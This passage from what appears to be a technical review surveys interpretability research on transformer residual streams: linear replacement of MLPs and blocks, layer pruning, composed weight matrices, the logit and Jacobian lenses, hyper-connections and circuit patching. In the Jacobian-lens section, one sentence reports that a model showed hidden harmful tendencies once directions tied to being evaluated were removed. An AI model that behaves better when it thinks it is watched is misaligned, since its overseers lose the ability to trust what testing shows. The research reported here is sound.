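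In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) ran the same kind of test on six models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. In GPT-2 Large, replacing a single MLP raised perplexity by 0.38% to 3.7%, depending on the layer. In Pythia-2.8B, the smallest increase was 1.9%, but replacing the first layer's MLP raised perplexity by 513%.

Balogh also measured the damage token by token. It was close to zero for the vast majority of tokens, and a thin tail accounted for most of it, which fits the long-tailed errors in OPT-1.3B. The tail was not a fixed set of words, since fewer than a third of the tokens that seemed to require the nonlinear MLP in one set of Wikipedia articles still required it in another. A small classifier that used the MLP's input worked better than a list of words. In GPT-2 Medium, it could send 25% to 56% of positions through the matrix while raising perplexity by less than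 1%.

Balogh also argued that some nonlinear MLPs were harmful, because GPT-2 Medium's perplexity improved by 10.2% after fine-tuning with four of them replaced by matrices. The control experiment weakens that argument, since ordinary fine-tuning with all MLPs intact improved perplexity by 14.8%. Only a version that could still use the full MLP for some tokens did better, at 17.3%.

### Replacing and removing whole blocks

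Replacing a whole block with a matrix $A$ leaves the skip in place even when the new model has no separate skip connection. The matrix can be written as $A = I + B$, where $I$ is the skip and $B$ replaces the block's update. Removing the block sets $B$ to zero and leaves only the skip, so neither experiment tests what happens when the skip is missing.

Salfati replaced the last block of Mistral 7B, which has 218 million parameters, with a matrix of 6.3 million, and perplexity rose by only 1.71. Replacing five blocks raised it by 151. The fit fell from 0.94 for the first replacement to 0.60 for the fifth, because each error changed the stream that the next block received. So a block can be nearly linear on its normal inputs but much less so once neighbouring blocks have been replaced.

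Shopkhoev and Ali (2025) had more success in *ReplaceMe*. They removed up to 25% of a model's blocks, replaced them with a linear map fitted on a small amount of text, and merged the map into the remaining weights. Without further training, the models kept about 90% of their benchmark performance. This result may differ from Salfati's partly because of the measure used, since a benchmark score can stay high while perplexity rises.

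Razzhigaev and colleagues removed the most linear layers one after another. Removing a few did little harm, and perplexity rose less when they replaced the removed layers with trained linear approximations. Given the formula above, this could have worked either because the removed updates were linear or because they were small enough for the model to do without.

Deleting one layer often has little effect. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, deleted each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B, one at a time. Only the first was crucial, and removing any other barely raised the average loss.

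The same paper contains evidence that these layers still do useful work. Belrose and colleagues compared each layer's update with the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. In every layer, the update pointed away from the gradient at least 95% of the time. The cosine similarities never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude, but they were far larger than for random vectors with the same 8.4 million entries. Each layer slightly improves the prediction, and if one is removed, the others can largely make up for it.

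Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, skipped longer runs of layers in Llama2-7B. The model got gradually worse as they skipped more of the middle layers, while skipping early layers was catastrophic. To test whether the middle layers all do the same job, they replaced them with copies of the central layer. This was much worse than skipping them, which means the middle layers do different things even though their stream vectors are similar.

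*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* tests how skipping a layer affects the layers after it, removing one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time on ten school-level maths problems. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model changed later layers' updates only slightly, but it changed the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping one in the first half. Skipping late layers only at earlier positions hardly changed the predictions at later positions. The paper concludes that the second half of the model mostly refines the current prediction and computes little that later tokens use. Qwen 3 32B was an exception, as its late layers drew heavily on information that the early layers had collected.

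Belrose and colleagues found almost no effect on the prediction, whereas the Llama experiment found a clear one. The two studies used different models and also summarised their results differently. Belrose's group averaged the loss over ordinary text, while the Llama researchers recorded the largest change across positions and prompts. We would expect both results if a layer matters a great deal for a few tokens and hardly at all for the rest, as Balogh found for MLPs.

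Methods for choosing which blocks to delete have the same problem as the linearity score. Block Influence, a common method, selects the blocks that rotate the stream least for deletion. In *Output-Aware Block Influence*, Lemoi, Tripathy and colleagues (2026) instead estimated how much each block's change affects the final stream. With the same share of blocks removed, their scores gave accuracies up to 19 percentage points higher across three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters.

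Replacing an update with its average can unexpectedly do more harm than deleting it. Removing the last MLP of Mistral 7B raised perplexity by 3.05, but replacing it with its average output raised perplexity by 4.51. Salfati took this to mean that the MLP's value lies in what it adds for each particular token. That would explain why both changes do harm, but not why averaging the output did more harm than deleting it.

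### Cutting the link from attention to the MLP

The skip connection can also make one sublayer look independent of another. In *First Attentions Last*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2025) asked whether an MLP needs the attention update from its own block when the residual stream already contains the attention updates from all earlier blocks.

They compared the inputs to the MLPs in successive blocks using CKA, a similarity measure that equals 1 for equivalent sets of vectors. In LLaMA2-7B, these inputs had an average similarity of 0.98, while the attention updates had only 0.60. This suggests that one more attention update makes little difference to the MLP's input.

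To test this, they cut the link in every block of the trained model, which changes the block to

$$x + \text{Attn}(N(x)) + \text{MLP}(N(x))$$

The attention update still enters the stream and reaches later blocks, but the MLP in the same block no longer reads it. For comparison, they also removed attention entirely. The table gives the perplexities:

| Model | Intact | Links cut | Attention removed |
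|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 7.39 | 892 | 5,340 |
| CodeLLaMA-34B | 1.80 | 37 | 1,485 |
| LLaMA3.2-11B-Vision | 25.1 | 505 | 3,996 |

Kim and colleagues emphasise that cutting the links does much less harm than removing attention, though they acknowledge that the harm is still large. The difference looks smaller when measured by loss, the logarithm of perplexity. In LLaMA2-7B, cutting the links raised the loss by 4.8, which was 73% of the increase from removing attention. In CodeLLaMA-34B, the share was 45%. The average similarity of 0.98 between the MLPs' inputs therefore did not show that the model could work without the part that differed. The experiment cut all the links at once, so errors could build up from block to block, and cutting a single link might do far less damage.

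The links are nearly optional in training, though a model trained with them comes to depend on them. Kim and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch with only the first block's link in place, and it reached a perplexity of 17.98, compared with 17.75 for the ordinary design. The Pythia models go further and run attention and the MLP in parallel in every block.

### Generated text suffers first

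Most of these experiments measured perplexity on existing text, where the model receives the correct previous tokens at every step. Multiple-choice benchmarks are also easier than generation, because the researcher usually just picks the listed answer with the highest probability. When a model generates text, it has to continue from its own output, including any errors.

*What Layers When* (Laitenberger, Kopiczko et al., 2025) compared generation with multiple choice on Llama-3.2-1B. At each layer, a random share of tokens bypassed the computation, and the skip connection carried their vectors forward unchanged. The researchers also trained gates, small functions that learn which tokens can bypass a sublayer with the least harm. In the generation tasks, the model answered maths and common-sense questions after writing out its reasoning. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

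| Computation saved | Generation, random skipping | Generation, trained gates | Multiple choice, random skipping | Multiple choice, trained gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 23.5 | 49.1 | 47.4 |
| 5% | 10.3 | 23.1 | – | – |
| 10% | 2.2 | 22.6 | – | – |
| 15% | 1.7 | 22.1 | 25.6 | 38.9 |

Randomly skipping 5% of the computation reduced the model's generation accuracy by two thirds. At 15%, the model seems to keep about half of its multiple-choice accuracy but only a twentieth of its generation accuracy. Much of that difference comes from guessing. The model scored 20.3% on common-sense questions with five options and 51.1% on WinoGrande, which has two. Random guessing would score about the same, so the model had lost its ability on these tasks.

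The trained gates preserved performance much better, which suggests that the choice of tokens matters at least as much as the amount skipped. However, the gates and the model were trained together, so the results apply to a model that had learned to tolerate skipping. That model also started with lower generation accuracy than the original.

Removing a single layer can disrupt generation. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) deleted one layer at a time and tested maths, programming and summarisation. Removing certain layers sharply reduced performance in maths and programming, and which layers these were depended on the model family. Summarisation remained largely stable. Sun and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Llama2-7B, where scores for maths and science questions fell fastest as they skipped more layers.

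Guessing can't explain the whole difference between the measures. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) used questions that the intact model could answer both freely and from a list of options. After pruning, the model often failed to produce the answer but still picked it from the list. In those cases, it retained enough information to rank the right answer above the few other options, but not above every other token in the vocabulary.

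Errors also accumulate as the model generates text. According to *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026), multiple-choice tasks normally depend only on the first decoding step, while in generation each wrong token becomes part of the input for the next. The pruned and original models then continue from different texts, and their outputs diverge further. If skipping gave each token a 1% chance of an error that ruins the answer, a 200-token solution would be correct only about 13% of the time.

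This also limits the conclusions we can draw from the late layers of Llama 3.1 70B. Skipping them at earlier positions barely affected later predictions, but the experiment kept the text fixed. The layers still mattered for the current token, and during generation a different token changes the input to every later prediction.

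## Multiplying weights across the layers of a language model

In the modular addition models, researchers multiplied the MLP's output matrix by the unembedding matrix, which described the route through the MLP and left out the skip connection around it. Multiplying weights from distant layers of a language model instead describes the route along the skip connections and leaves out the layers in between. If an early layer writes to the residual stream with $W_O$ and a much later one reads from it with $W_I$, the composed matrix $W_I W_O$ describes only what the skip connections carry from one to the other.

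### The routes that the product leaves out

Suppose the early layer's output changes by a small vector $\delta$. Each sublayer in between passes $\delta$ along its skip connection and also responds to it. For small changes the response is $J\delta$, where $J$ is the sublayer's Jacobian, the matrix of its derivatives at the current input. One sublayer therefore turns $\delta$ into $(I + J)\delta$, and two in a row turn it into

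$$(I + J_2)(I + J_1)\,\delta = \delta + J_1\delta + J_2\delta + J_2J_1\delta$$

The change $\delta$ can go around both sublayers, through either one, or through both. The composed matrix keeps only the route around both, which carries $\delta$ unchanged. With ten sublayers in between, it keeps one of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, routes.

How much this matters depends on the size and direction of the responses. Suppose each sublayer returns a vector one tenth as long as the one it receives. If all the responses point in the same direction as $\delta$, every sublayer multiplies the signal by 1.1, and the later layer receives 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.59, times the direct part. If the 1,024 terms are all at right angles to one another, their squared lengths add, and the total is only $\sqrt{1.01^{10}}$, or about 1.05, times as long as the direct part.

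| Sublayers on the route | Number of routes | Combined length if all effects align | Share of squared length if all are orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (direct) | 1 | 1.00 | 90.5% |
| 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 9.1% |
| 2 | 45 | 0.45 | 0.4% |
| 3 or more | 968 | 0.14 | 0.01% |
| All | 1,024 | 2.59 | 100% |

In the aligned case, the composed matrix misses 61% of the signal, and the ten routes that each pass through one sublayer together carry as much signal as the direct route. The gap between the two cases grows with depth. A model with 32 blocks has 61 sublayers between its first and last MLPs. Under the same assumptions, its total signal is 335 times the direct route's if the effects align and 1.35 times if they are orthogonal.

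The composed matrix $W_I W_O$ can also show a connection when a sublayer in between cancels $\delta$, as some neurons and heads seem to do with earlier output. In that case $J\delta = -\delta$, and nothing remains for the later layer to read. If the later layer reads only a direction at right angles to $\delta$, the matrix shows no connection, and any influence has to come through the omitted routes. This can happen even when those routes add only 5% to the signal's length.

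### Reading composed matrices in practice

Elhage and colleagues had a good reason to look at pairs of layers instead of the stream itself. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many neurons as there are dimensions have written to the stream, so their signals have to share the same space. A composed matrix isolates the connection between one sender and one receiver. The models they analysed had at most two layers and no MLPs, and once they held the attention weights fixed, every $J$ was a fixed matrix too. They could therefore write out all the routes.

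Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the approach to every weight matrix of GPT-2 medium, a full language model with MLPs. Let $E$ be the embedding matrix, with one column per vocabulary item, which GPT-2 also uses to compute its output scores. Multiplying a stream vector $x$ (written as a row) by $E$ gives one score per vocabulary item. If $E'$ is a matrix with $EE' = I$, then the output of an attention head with combined value and output matrix $W_{VO}$ has the scores

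$$x\,W_{VO}\,E = (xE)\,(E'\,W_{VO}\,E)$$

The second bracket is a table showing which vocabulary items the head promotes for each item present in the stream. It corresponds to the OV circuit in a one-layer model, but applies to a head at any depth.

The equation is exact for any $x$. Reading the table as a relation between words also requires a middle layer to represent words in the same directions as the embedding and the output do. Dar and colleagues assumed this, based on the residual stream view. The table for a head in layer 10 includes only the route along the skip connections from the embedding to layer 10 and from there to the output, and omits all the other layers. They also replaced $E'$ with the transpose of $E$, which is not an exact inverse, because a person can read only the top few of about 50,000 scores. With the usual exact inverse, those few represented the vector poorly.

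Their experiments suggest that the assumption holds at least partly. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 on film reviews and projected the changes in its weights, they got words that express opinions about films. When they used the projection to compare two BERT models trained from different random seeds, each layer of one matched the same layer of the other. Finally, they passed the representations of a fine-tuned sentiment classifier through vocabulary space into a model that had only been pretrained. In 30% of cases the combination classified film reviews with 70% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. These experiments compare weights with human expectations or with other models' weights, so they don't measure how much of a head's effect in the running model travels by the routes that the table omits.

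### Freezing the normalisation

Even the direct route is not a fixed matrix if the later layer normalises its input. Dar and colleagues ignored normalisation on the grounds that it changes only a vector's length. The division step does only that, but the other steps of layer normalisation can change the vector's direction unless the analyst first folds them into the neighbouring weights.

The usual way to deal with the division is to record the divisor in one run and hold it fixed. This makes the step linear, but it overlooks the effect that a change in the stream has on the divisor. Let $s$ be the root mean square of the stream's entries and $\hat{x}$ the stream scaled to length one. A small change $\delta$ then changes the normalised vector by

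$$\frac{1}{s}\big(\delta - \hat{x}\,\hat{x}^\top\delta\big)$$

whereas the frozen version predicts $\delta / s$. The two agree if $\delta$ is at right angles to the stream. If $\delta$ only makes the stream longer, the true effect is zero. Frozen normalisation therefore exaggerates updates that reinforce what the stream already contains, and most updates in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B are of that kind.

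He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, froze more than the normalisation. They studied a six-layer transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. To trace what the heads copy, they held the attention weights constant. They also held constant the gate by which an MLP's activation function multiplies its input, which for ReLU is either zero or one. They could then split the input of any component into contributions from earlier sublayers, select the largest, and split those in turn.

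Each of these steps uses only the direct route between two components, but chaining the steps through the layers in between can recover routes that a single composed matrix omits. The result applies to only one input at a time, because gates, attention weights and divisors all change with the input.

### Interference weights

The alternative is to train a model without normalisation. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) did this at Anthropic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Because the MLP is nonlinear, they trained a transcoder to substitute for it. The transcoder computes the MLP's output from 4,096 features, few of which are active at once, and each feature should respond to one recognisable pattern. They added the transcoder's errors back to keep the output exact. Multiplying out the connections between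 tokens, positions, features and logits then gave about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters.

All these connections share a stream with 256 dimensions. The table that links the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions directly to the logits has about 21 million entries, but its rank is at most 256, so training can't set the entries independently. A change that improves one entry shifts many others. Turner and colleagues use the term "interference weights" for the entries that are useless or harmful.

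In one of their examples, the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN" in the word ACETYLCHOLINE. The largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The logits are the sum of contributions from the direct path, the attention layer and the MLP. None of the three gives "E" its highest score, so any one of them alone would lead to the wrong prediction. "E" has the highest total because all three score it fairly highly.

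To find interference weights, they measured each weight's helpfulness, the average rise in loss when they removed it. This is expensive to compute for most weights, so they also used a cheaper measure, effectiveness, which estimates how much removing the weight would change the output probabilities. For a weight $w$ that affects the logit of token $j$, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\big]$$

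Here $s$ is the activity of the weight's source and $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$, averaged over about 537 million tokens of text. A large weight has little effect if its token is always very improbable when the source is active. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the strongest weights from "IN".

When they removed the least effective weights first, the model could do without most of them:

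| Virtual weights kept | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 0.011 |
| 15% | 0.070 |

The full model's loss was 3.38. Removing the smallest weights first was far worse at every level, so an entry's size in a composed matrix is a poor guide to its importance.

The remaining weights are still too many to read. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Turner and colleagues estimated that 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is about 8 million weights, nearly three times as many as the model has parameters. They suspect that better measures of importance won't help much, and that researchers need a better set of units than tokens and transcoder features.

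Another of their cases shows that a weight can be correct for its own route and still be misleading. One feature detects line breaks in computer code, yet its largest direct weights come from positions in the text. The attention layer also carries position information to this feature, and the two inputs nearly cancel. When one rises by 1, the other falls by about 0.99, and their sum never exceeds about 30% of the feature's activation threshold. The most important weights are the direct ones from line breaks and other whitespace tokens, which determine how much input the feature needs from attention. This model has only one attention layer between the embedding and the MLP, but in a deep model, dozens of sublayers could cancel a direct connection in the same way.

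In larger models, Anthropic's researchers have traced one prompt at a time to avoid interference weights. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed this method on an 18-layer language model, and a companion paper applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to Turner and colleagues, many of Haiku's virtual weights went unused across millions of tokens because the features they connected were never active together.

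### From an additive stream to the logit lens

Researchers also drop the layers in between when they read a prediction from the middle of a model. The logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes the stream at an intermediate layer and applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to it, as though the remaining layers did not exist. It replaces the whole product of $(I + J)$ terms with $I$. The usual justification runs roughly as follows:

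1. Every sublayer adds its update to the stream, so the final stream is the sum of the embedding and all the updates.
2. The stream at layer 20 is therefore the part of that sum that the model has computed so far.
3. The unembedding is linear, so this part makes its own separate contribution to the logits, apart from the final normalisation.
4. That contribution shows what the model is inclined to predict at layer 20, and adding a vector to the stream there changes the final logits by the vector's product with the unembedding.

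The first three statements are true of any ordinary transformer, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. It requires later updates to change little or not at all when the stream changes, and layer 20 to represent words in the same directions as the last layer. The second half of statement 4 is also the reasoning behind steering, in which researchers add a vector to the stream to change a model's behaviour.

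John Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, rejects this step in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. The stream is the sum of the updates, so it is linear in them. But each update is computed from the stream, so adding a vector at one layer changes every later update through nonlinear functions.

A stream with a single coordinate $x$ shows the problem. Suppose a later sublayer adds $-\text{ReLU}(x)$. If $x = 1$, the result is $1 - 1 = 0$, and first adding 1 to the stream gives $2 - 2 = 0$, so the addition has no effect. If $x = -1$, the sublayer adds nothing, and first adding 1 to the stream raises the result from $-1$ to $0$, which is the full effect. The effect of an added vector can therefore depend on what is already in the stream, even though the stream is always an exact sum.

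Hewitt adds that this kind of linearity does not depend on skip connections. In a network without them, each layer's activation is also a weighted sum of all the layer outputs so far, with a weight of one on the latest and zero on the rest. If this made a transformer linear, every other neural network would be linear too.

This shows that additive skip connections do not make a network linear, but networks with and without them still differ. In a transformer, expanding the product of the $(I + J_l)$ factors always produces the term $I$, so there is one route on which an added vector reaches the output unchanged. Without skip connections, only the product $J_L \cdots J_1$ remains, and no such route exists. The logit lens and steering work only if this route outweighs the others, which skip connections do not guarantee.

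A smaller part of the objection depends on the architecture. Hewitt denies that MLPs write to the stream linearly, based on a formula that normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the stream. An ordinary pre-norm model doesn't do this, so its MLP's output is a linear function of the neuron activations. The main argument still holds, because those activations depend nonlinearly on the stream.

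Hewitt doesn't conclude that linear tools fail. Adding vectors to the residual stream often produces the intended change, and skip connections may make it easier to learn functions for which this works. But the evidence that a method works has to come from experiments with that method, not from the architecture.

### What experiments say about linear readouts

The logit lens works best near the output, where few layers remain. In earlier layers its readouts are often meaningless, which Barez and colleagues attribute to the assumption that intermediate layers already use the output's format. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues corrects for this with a matrix and an offset for each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction. But the trained map can hide intermediate steps by skipping straight to the final answer.

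The most direct test so far of replacing the later layers with a matrix comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens measures the replacement matrix instead of assuming it. For layer $\ell$ it is

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The average runs over 1,000 prompts, over all positions $t$, and over the same and all later positions $t'$. For a single prompt with $t' = t$, the derivative is exactly the product of the $(I + J)$ terms, so it includes every route. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity.

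In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens produced readable words in layers where the logit lens did not. This supports Hewitt on the specific point, because the direct route alone is a poor substitute for the rest of the model in those layers. It also supports the view that a linear tool can work. When the researchers suppressed the directions found by the lens, the model still wrote fluently but did worse at complex reasoning. In some tests they removed only the directions associated with being evaluated, and the model then showed harmful tendencies that were otherwise hidden. These effects indicate that the directions play a role in the model's computation and don't merely correlate with it.

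Using a single matrix unavoidably limits the method. Readouts were noisy in about the first third of the model, and averaging can hide a strong effect. If a route adds half of a signal in one context and subtracts half in another, the two cancel in the average, and the result looks like the skip connection alone. Skip connections carry information only within one position, so a vector can affect later tokens only through attention. The Jacobian lens includes those effects, unlike the logit lens, but the main findings held when the measurement included only effects on the current position.

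*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reproduced the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, but *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* did not reproduce them on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. A high linearity score doesn't show which models and layers these readouts are reliable for, because the skip connection alone raises the score.

### When a learned matrix replaces the identity

All of this assumes that the direct route leaves a signal unchanged. Hyper-connections, a 2024 design, drop that assumption. The model keeps $n$ parallel streams, usually four, as the rows of a matrix $x_\ell$. As *mHC* writes it, each sublayer $f$ changes them to

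$$x_{\ell+1} = H^{\text{res}}_\ell\, x_\ell + (H^{\text{post}}_\ell)^\top f\big(H^{\text{pre}}_\ell\, x_\ell\big)$$

The row $H^{\text{pre}}$ merges the streams into one input for the sublayer, $H^{\text{post}}$ distributes the sublayer's output among the streams, and the $n \times n$ matrix $H^{\text{res}}$ mixes the streams. With one stream and all three set to 1, they reduce to the ordinary residual connection.

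Virtual weights survive in a modified form. The mixing matrices combine whole streams and never mix the coordinates within a stream. If sublayer $a$ writes and a later sublayer $b$ reads, the direct route between them is therefore the old composed matrix multiplied by a single number:

$$c\; W_I W_O, \qquad c = H^{\text{pre}}_b\, \big(H^{\text{res}}_{b-1} \cdots H^{\text{res}}_{a+1}\big)\, (H^{\text{post}}_a)^\top$$

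In an ordinary transformer $c$ is always 1. Here it depends on the text, because the model computes its mixing weights from the streams. If $a$ writes only to one stream, $b$ reads only from another, and the streams don't mix between $a$ and $b$, then $c$ is zero and $a$ can't affect $b$ directly. An analyst who multiplied $W_I$ and $W_O$ would still see a direct connection.

Without constraints, $c$ can be negative or very large. In a 27-billion-parameter model, *mHC* found that the product of mixing matrices could amplify a signal almost 3,000 times. In the manifold-constrained version, each $H^{\text{res}}$ has non-negative entries, and its rows and columns each sum to one. Products of these matrices share that property, so they leave the average over the streams unchanged at any depth. The model only approximates the constraint, using 20 rounds of rescaling, so the largest measured amplification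 was about 1.6 rather than 1. With four streams, the constraints on the other two mappings keep $c$ between 0 and 8, so the direct route can shrink or grow but not change sign.

Mixing seems to help training. In an early experiment, unconstrained hyper-connections lowered the loss by 0.027, and $H^{\text{res}}$ alone accounted for 0.022 of that. Yet *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) found that in the manifold-constrained design and two of its variants, the learned mixing matrices stay close to the identity, so the streams hardly mix at any one layer. That would bring the direct route closer to an ordinary skip connection, but small amounts of mixing accumulate. If each stream kept 99% of its content at every sublayer and took the rest equally from the other three, only about 45% of a stream would still be its own after 100 sublayers.

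*cmHC* (2026) describes mHC-lite, a variant that meets the constraint exactly by building each mixing matrix as a weighted average of all possible reorderings of the streams (24 for four streams). *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) trains different streams for different objectives.

Several released models use the manifold-constrained design. DeepSeek (2026) lists it in the model card for V4-Pro and V4-Flash, which came out on 24 April. According to Sebastian Raschka, who documents model architectures, both models have four streams, with 7,168 entries per stream in V4-Pro and 4,096 in V4-Flash. The later V4.1-Flash also has four streams, but each sublayer merges them using weights that the previous sublayer computed. In Kimi K3, which uses Attention Residuals, the direct route between two sublayers also has a learned weight that varies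 with the text.

Using the logit lens on these models also requires choosing how to merge the streams. V4-Pro and V4-Flash copy the embedding into all four streams at the start, and after the last block a learned component merges them into one vector for the unembedding. To read a prediction from a middle layer, a researcher has to merge the streams early, but the learned component was trained only on streams from the end of the model.

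Averaging the streams would avoid that component, but it would treat them as equally important. Peng and colleagues tested this assumption in a 781-million-parameter model, holding the mixing matrices fixed at recorded values, much as others freeze normalisation. They zeroed two streams at a time and then restored one. For one pair, restoring the first stream undid 82% of the change in the model's output on average, and restoring the second undid only 67%, even though the two had similar contents.

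## Ablation and circuit studies in language models

An ablation experiment cuts some routes through a running model and leaves the rest open, whereas a composed matrix describes only one route. Researchers use ablations to find circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that they claim produce a behaviour. Skip connections carry each component's output to every later component at the same position, so they affect which routes an ablation cuts.

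### Three places to intervene

Many of these experiments use two inputs that differ mainly in the information under study. The researcher runs the model on one input and replaces part of its internal activity with values recorded on the other. This is resample ablation with a carefully chosen input, and researchers also call it activation patching. They can make the replacement in three places:

1. They can replace one component's update $u$ with $u'$. The skip around the component still carries the earlier stream, and later skips carry $u'$ to every later component, which responds to it.
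2. They can overwrite the whole stream at one layer and position. This replaces everything the position has gathered so far, including its embedding, and no skip at that position gets around the change. The original information can still reach the output from other positions, if later heads fetch it there.
3. They can patch the connection between one sender and one receiver. If the stream is $x$, the receiver reads $x - u + u'$, while every other component still reads $x$. The skips therefore continue to carry the original $u$ everywhere else.

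Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call components "nodes" and the connections between them "edges". A model with four sublayers has 16 routes from embedding to output at a single position, and the interventions cut very different numbers of them:

| Intervention | Routes cut |
|---|---|
| Replace the update of sublayer 2 | 8 |
| Overwrite the stream between sublayers 2 and 3 | 16 |
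| Patch the connection from sublayer 2 to sublayer 3 | 4 |
| Patch the connection from sublayer 2 to sublayer 4 | 2 |
| Patch the connection from sublayer 2 to the output | 2 |

All eight routes through sublayer 2 leave it by one of three connections. The skip around sublayer 3 can likewise be broken down into six connections, which run from each of the embedding, sublayer 1 and sublayer 2 to both sublayer 4 and the output. Removing the skip cuts all six, whereas patching them one at a time shows which ones the model depends on.

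### A head whose removal looks too harmless

Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of the correct answer, and a later head subtracts 1. When a researcher removes the first head, the later one subtracts only 0.2. The logit falls from 1 to −0.2, so the measured drop is 1.2, although the head contributed 2. Patching single connections separates the two effects:

| Experiment | First head adds | Later head adds | Total | Change |
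|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −1 | 1 | |
| Remove the first head | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| Cut only its connection to the output | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Cut only its connection to the later head | 2 | −0.2 | 1.8 | +0.8 |

The change of −2 is the head's direct effect, which travels along the skip connections to the output. The change of −1.2 is its total effect, which includes the responses of later components. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the direct effect. Here that is −1.2 − (−2) = 0.8.

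The total effect and the direct effect of a head are both correct measurements. The total effect predicts what happens if someone deletes the head, and the direct effect describes what the head contributes to the output of the intact model. A researcher who looks only at the total effect may leave an important head out of a circuit.

### The indirect object circuit

The best-known circuit in a language model completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should be followed by the indirect object, "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small does this, using its 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The correct name's logit is 3.56 above the other name's on average, and is the higher of the two 99.3% of the time.

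To find the responsible heads, Wang and colleagues developed path patching. It measures how one head, the sender, affects a chosen receiver, which can be the model's output or the query, key or value input of another head:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and record the activations.
2. Run the original again with the sender's output from the three-name version. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, but let the MLPs and normalisation steps respond.
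3. Record what the receiver would compute in this run.
4. Run the original once more, inserting only the recorded value at the receiver, and let everything after it respond normally.

Wang et al. averaged the effects over more than 200 pairs of sentences. Working back from the output, they found three heads in the tenth and eleventh layers that strongly raise the correct name's score. These "name mover" heads attend to a name and copy it. Four heads in the eighth and ninth layers steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. Earlier heads detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 heads, including two that lower the correct name's score.

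Wang and colleagues confirmed that name mover heads copy names. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP and multiplied it by a name mover's OV matrix and the unembedding matrix. The name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This calculation replaces all the layers in between with their skip connections, so the direct path is enough to identify what these heads copy.

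If the circuit finds the indirect object by excluding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned the indirect object again, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. An extra mention of the other name did not have this effect.

### What the 26 heads leave out

In path patching, a "direct" effect can travel along the skip connections or through MLPs, but not through other heads. Between a head in the tenth layer and the output, the effect can go through or around each of three MLPs, which gives eight routes. Only one uses skip connections alone. Between a repetition detector in the first layer and a steering head in the eighth, there are seven MLPs and 128 routes. A large direct effect therefore doesn't show that the receiver reads the sender's output in its original form.

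The MLPs are essential to the task, and Wang and colleagues left them running in the circuit. When they removed the MLPs one at a time, only the first mattered much. But removing all the others together changed the correct name's average lead from 3.56 to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name on average. The 26 heads account for how information moves between positions, but they can't do the task with only skip connections between them.

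To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output. They did the same to the circuit's own heads at positions where the circuit doesn't use them. They computed the averages separately for each sentence template, over sentences with three unrelated names, because averages over the original sentences would have preserved anything those sentences have in common, including the repetition of one name. The resulting lead was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's lead.

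A simpler circuit, without the heads that lower the correct name's score or the backup heads described below, came closer, with a lead within 0.1 of the full model's. Wang and colleagues still preferred the larger circuit because it matched the model better when they removed further heads from both. But in the hardest cases they found, the larger circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, almost the model's entire lead.

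Removing the three name movers shows why a good match isn't enough. The model's lead for the correct name fell by only 5%. Eight other heads contributed more, and the heads that normally lower the correct name's score did so less. Wang and colleagues called the eight "backup name movers" and suggested that dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, had led the model to learn this behaviour by making it robust to missing parts.

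### The same circuit under other ablations

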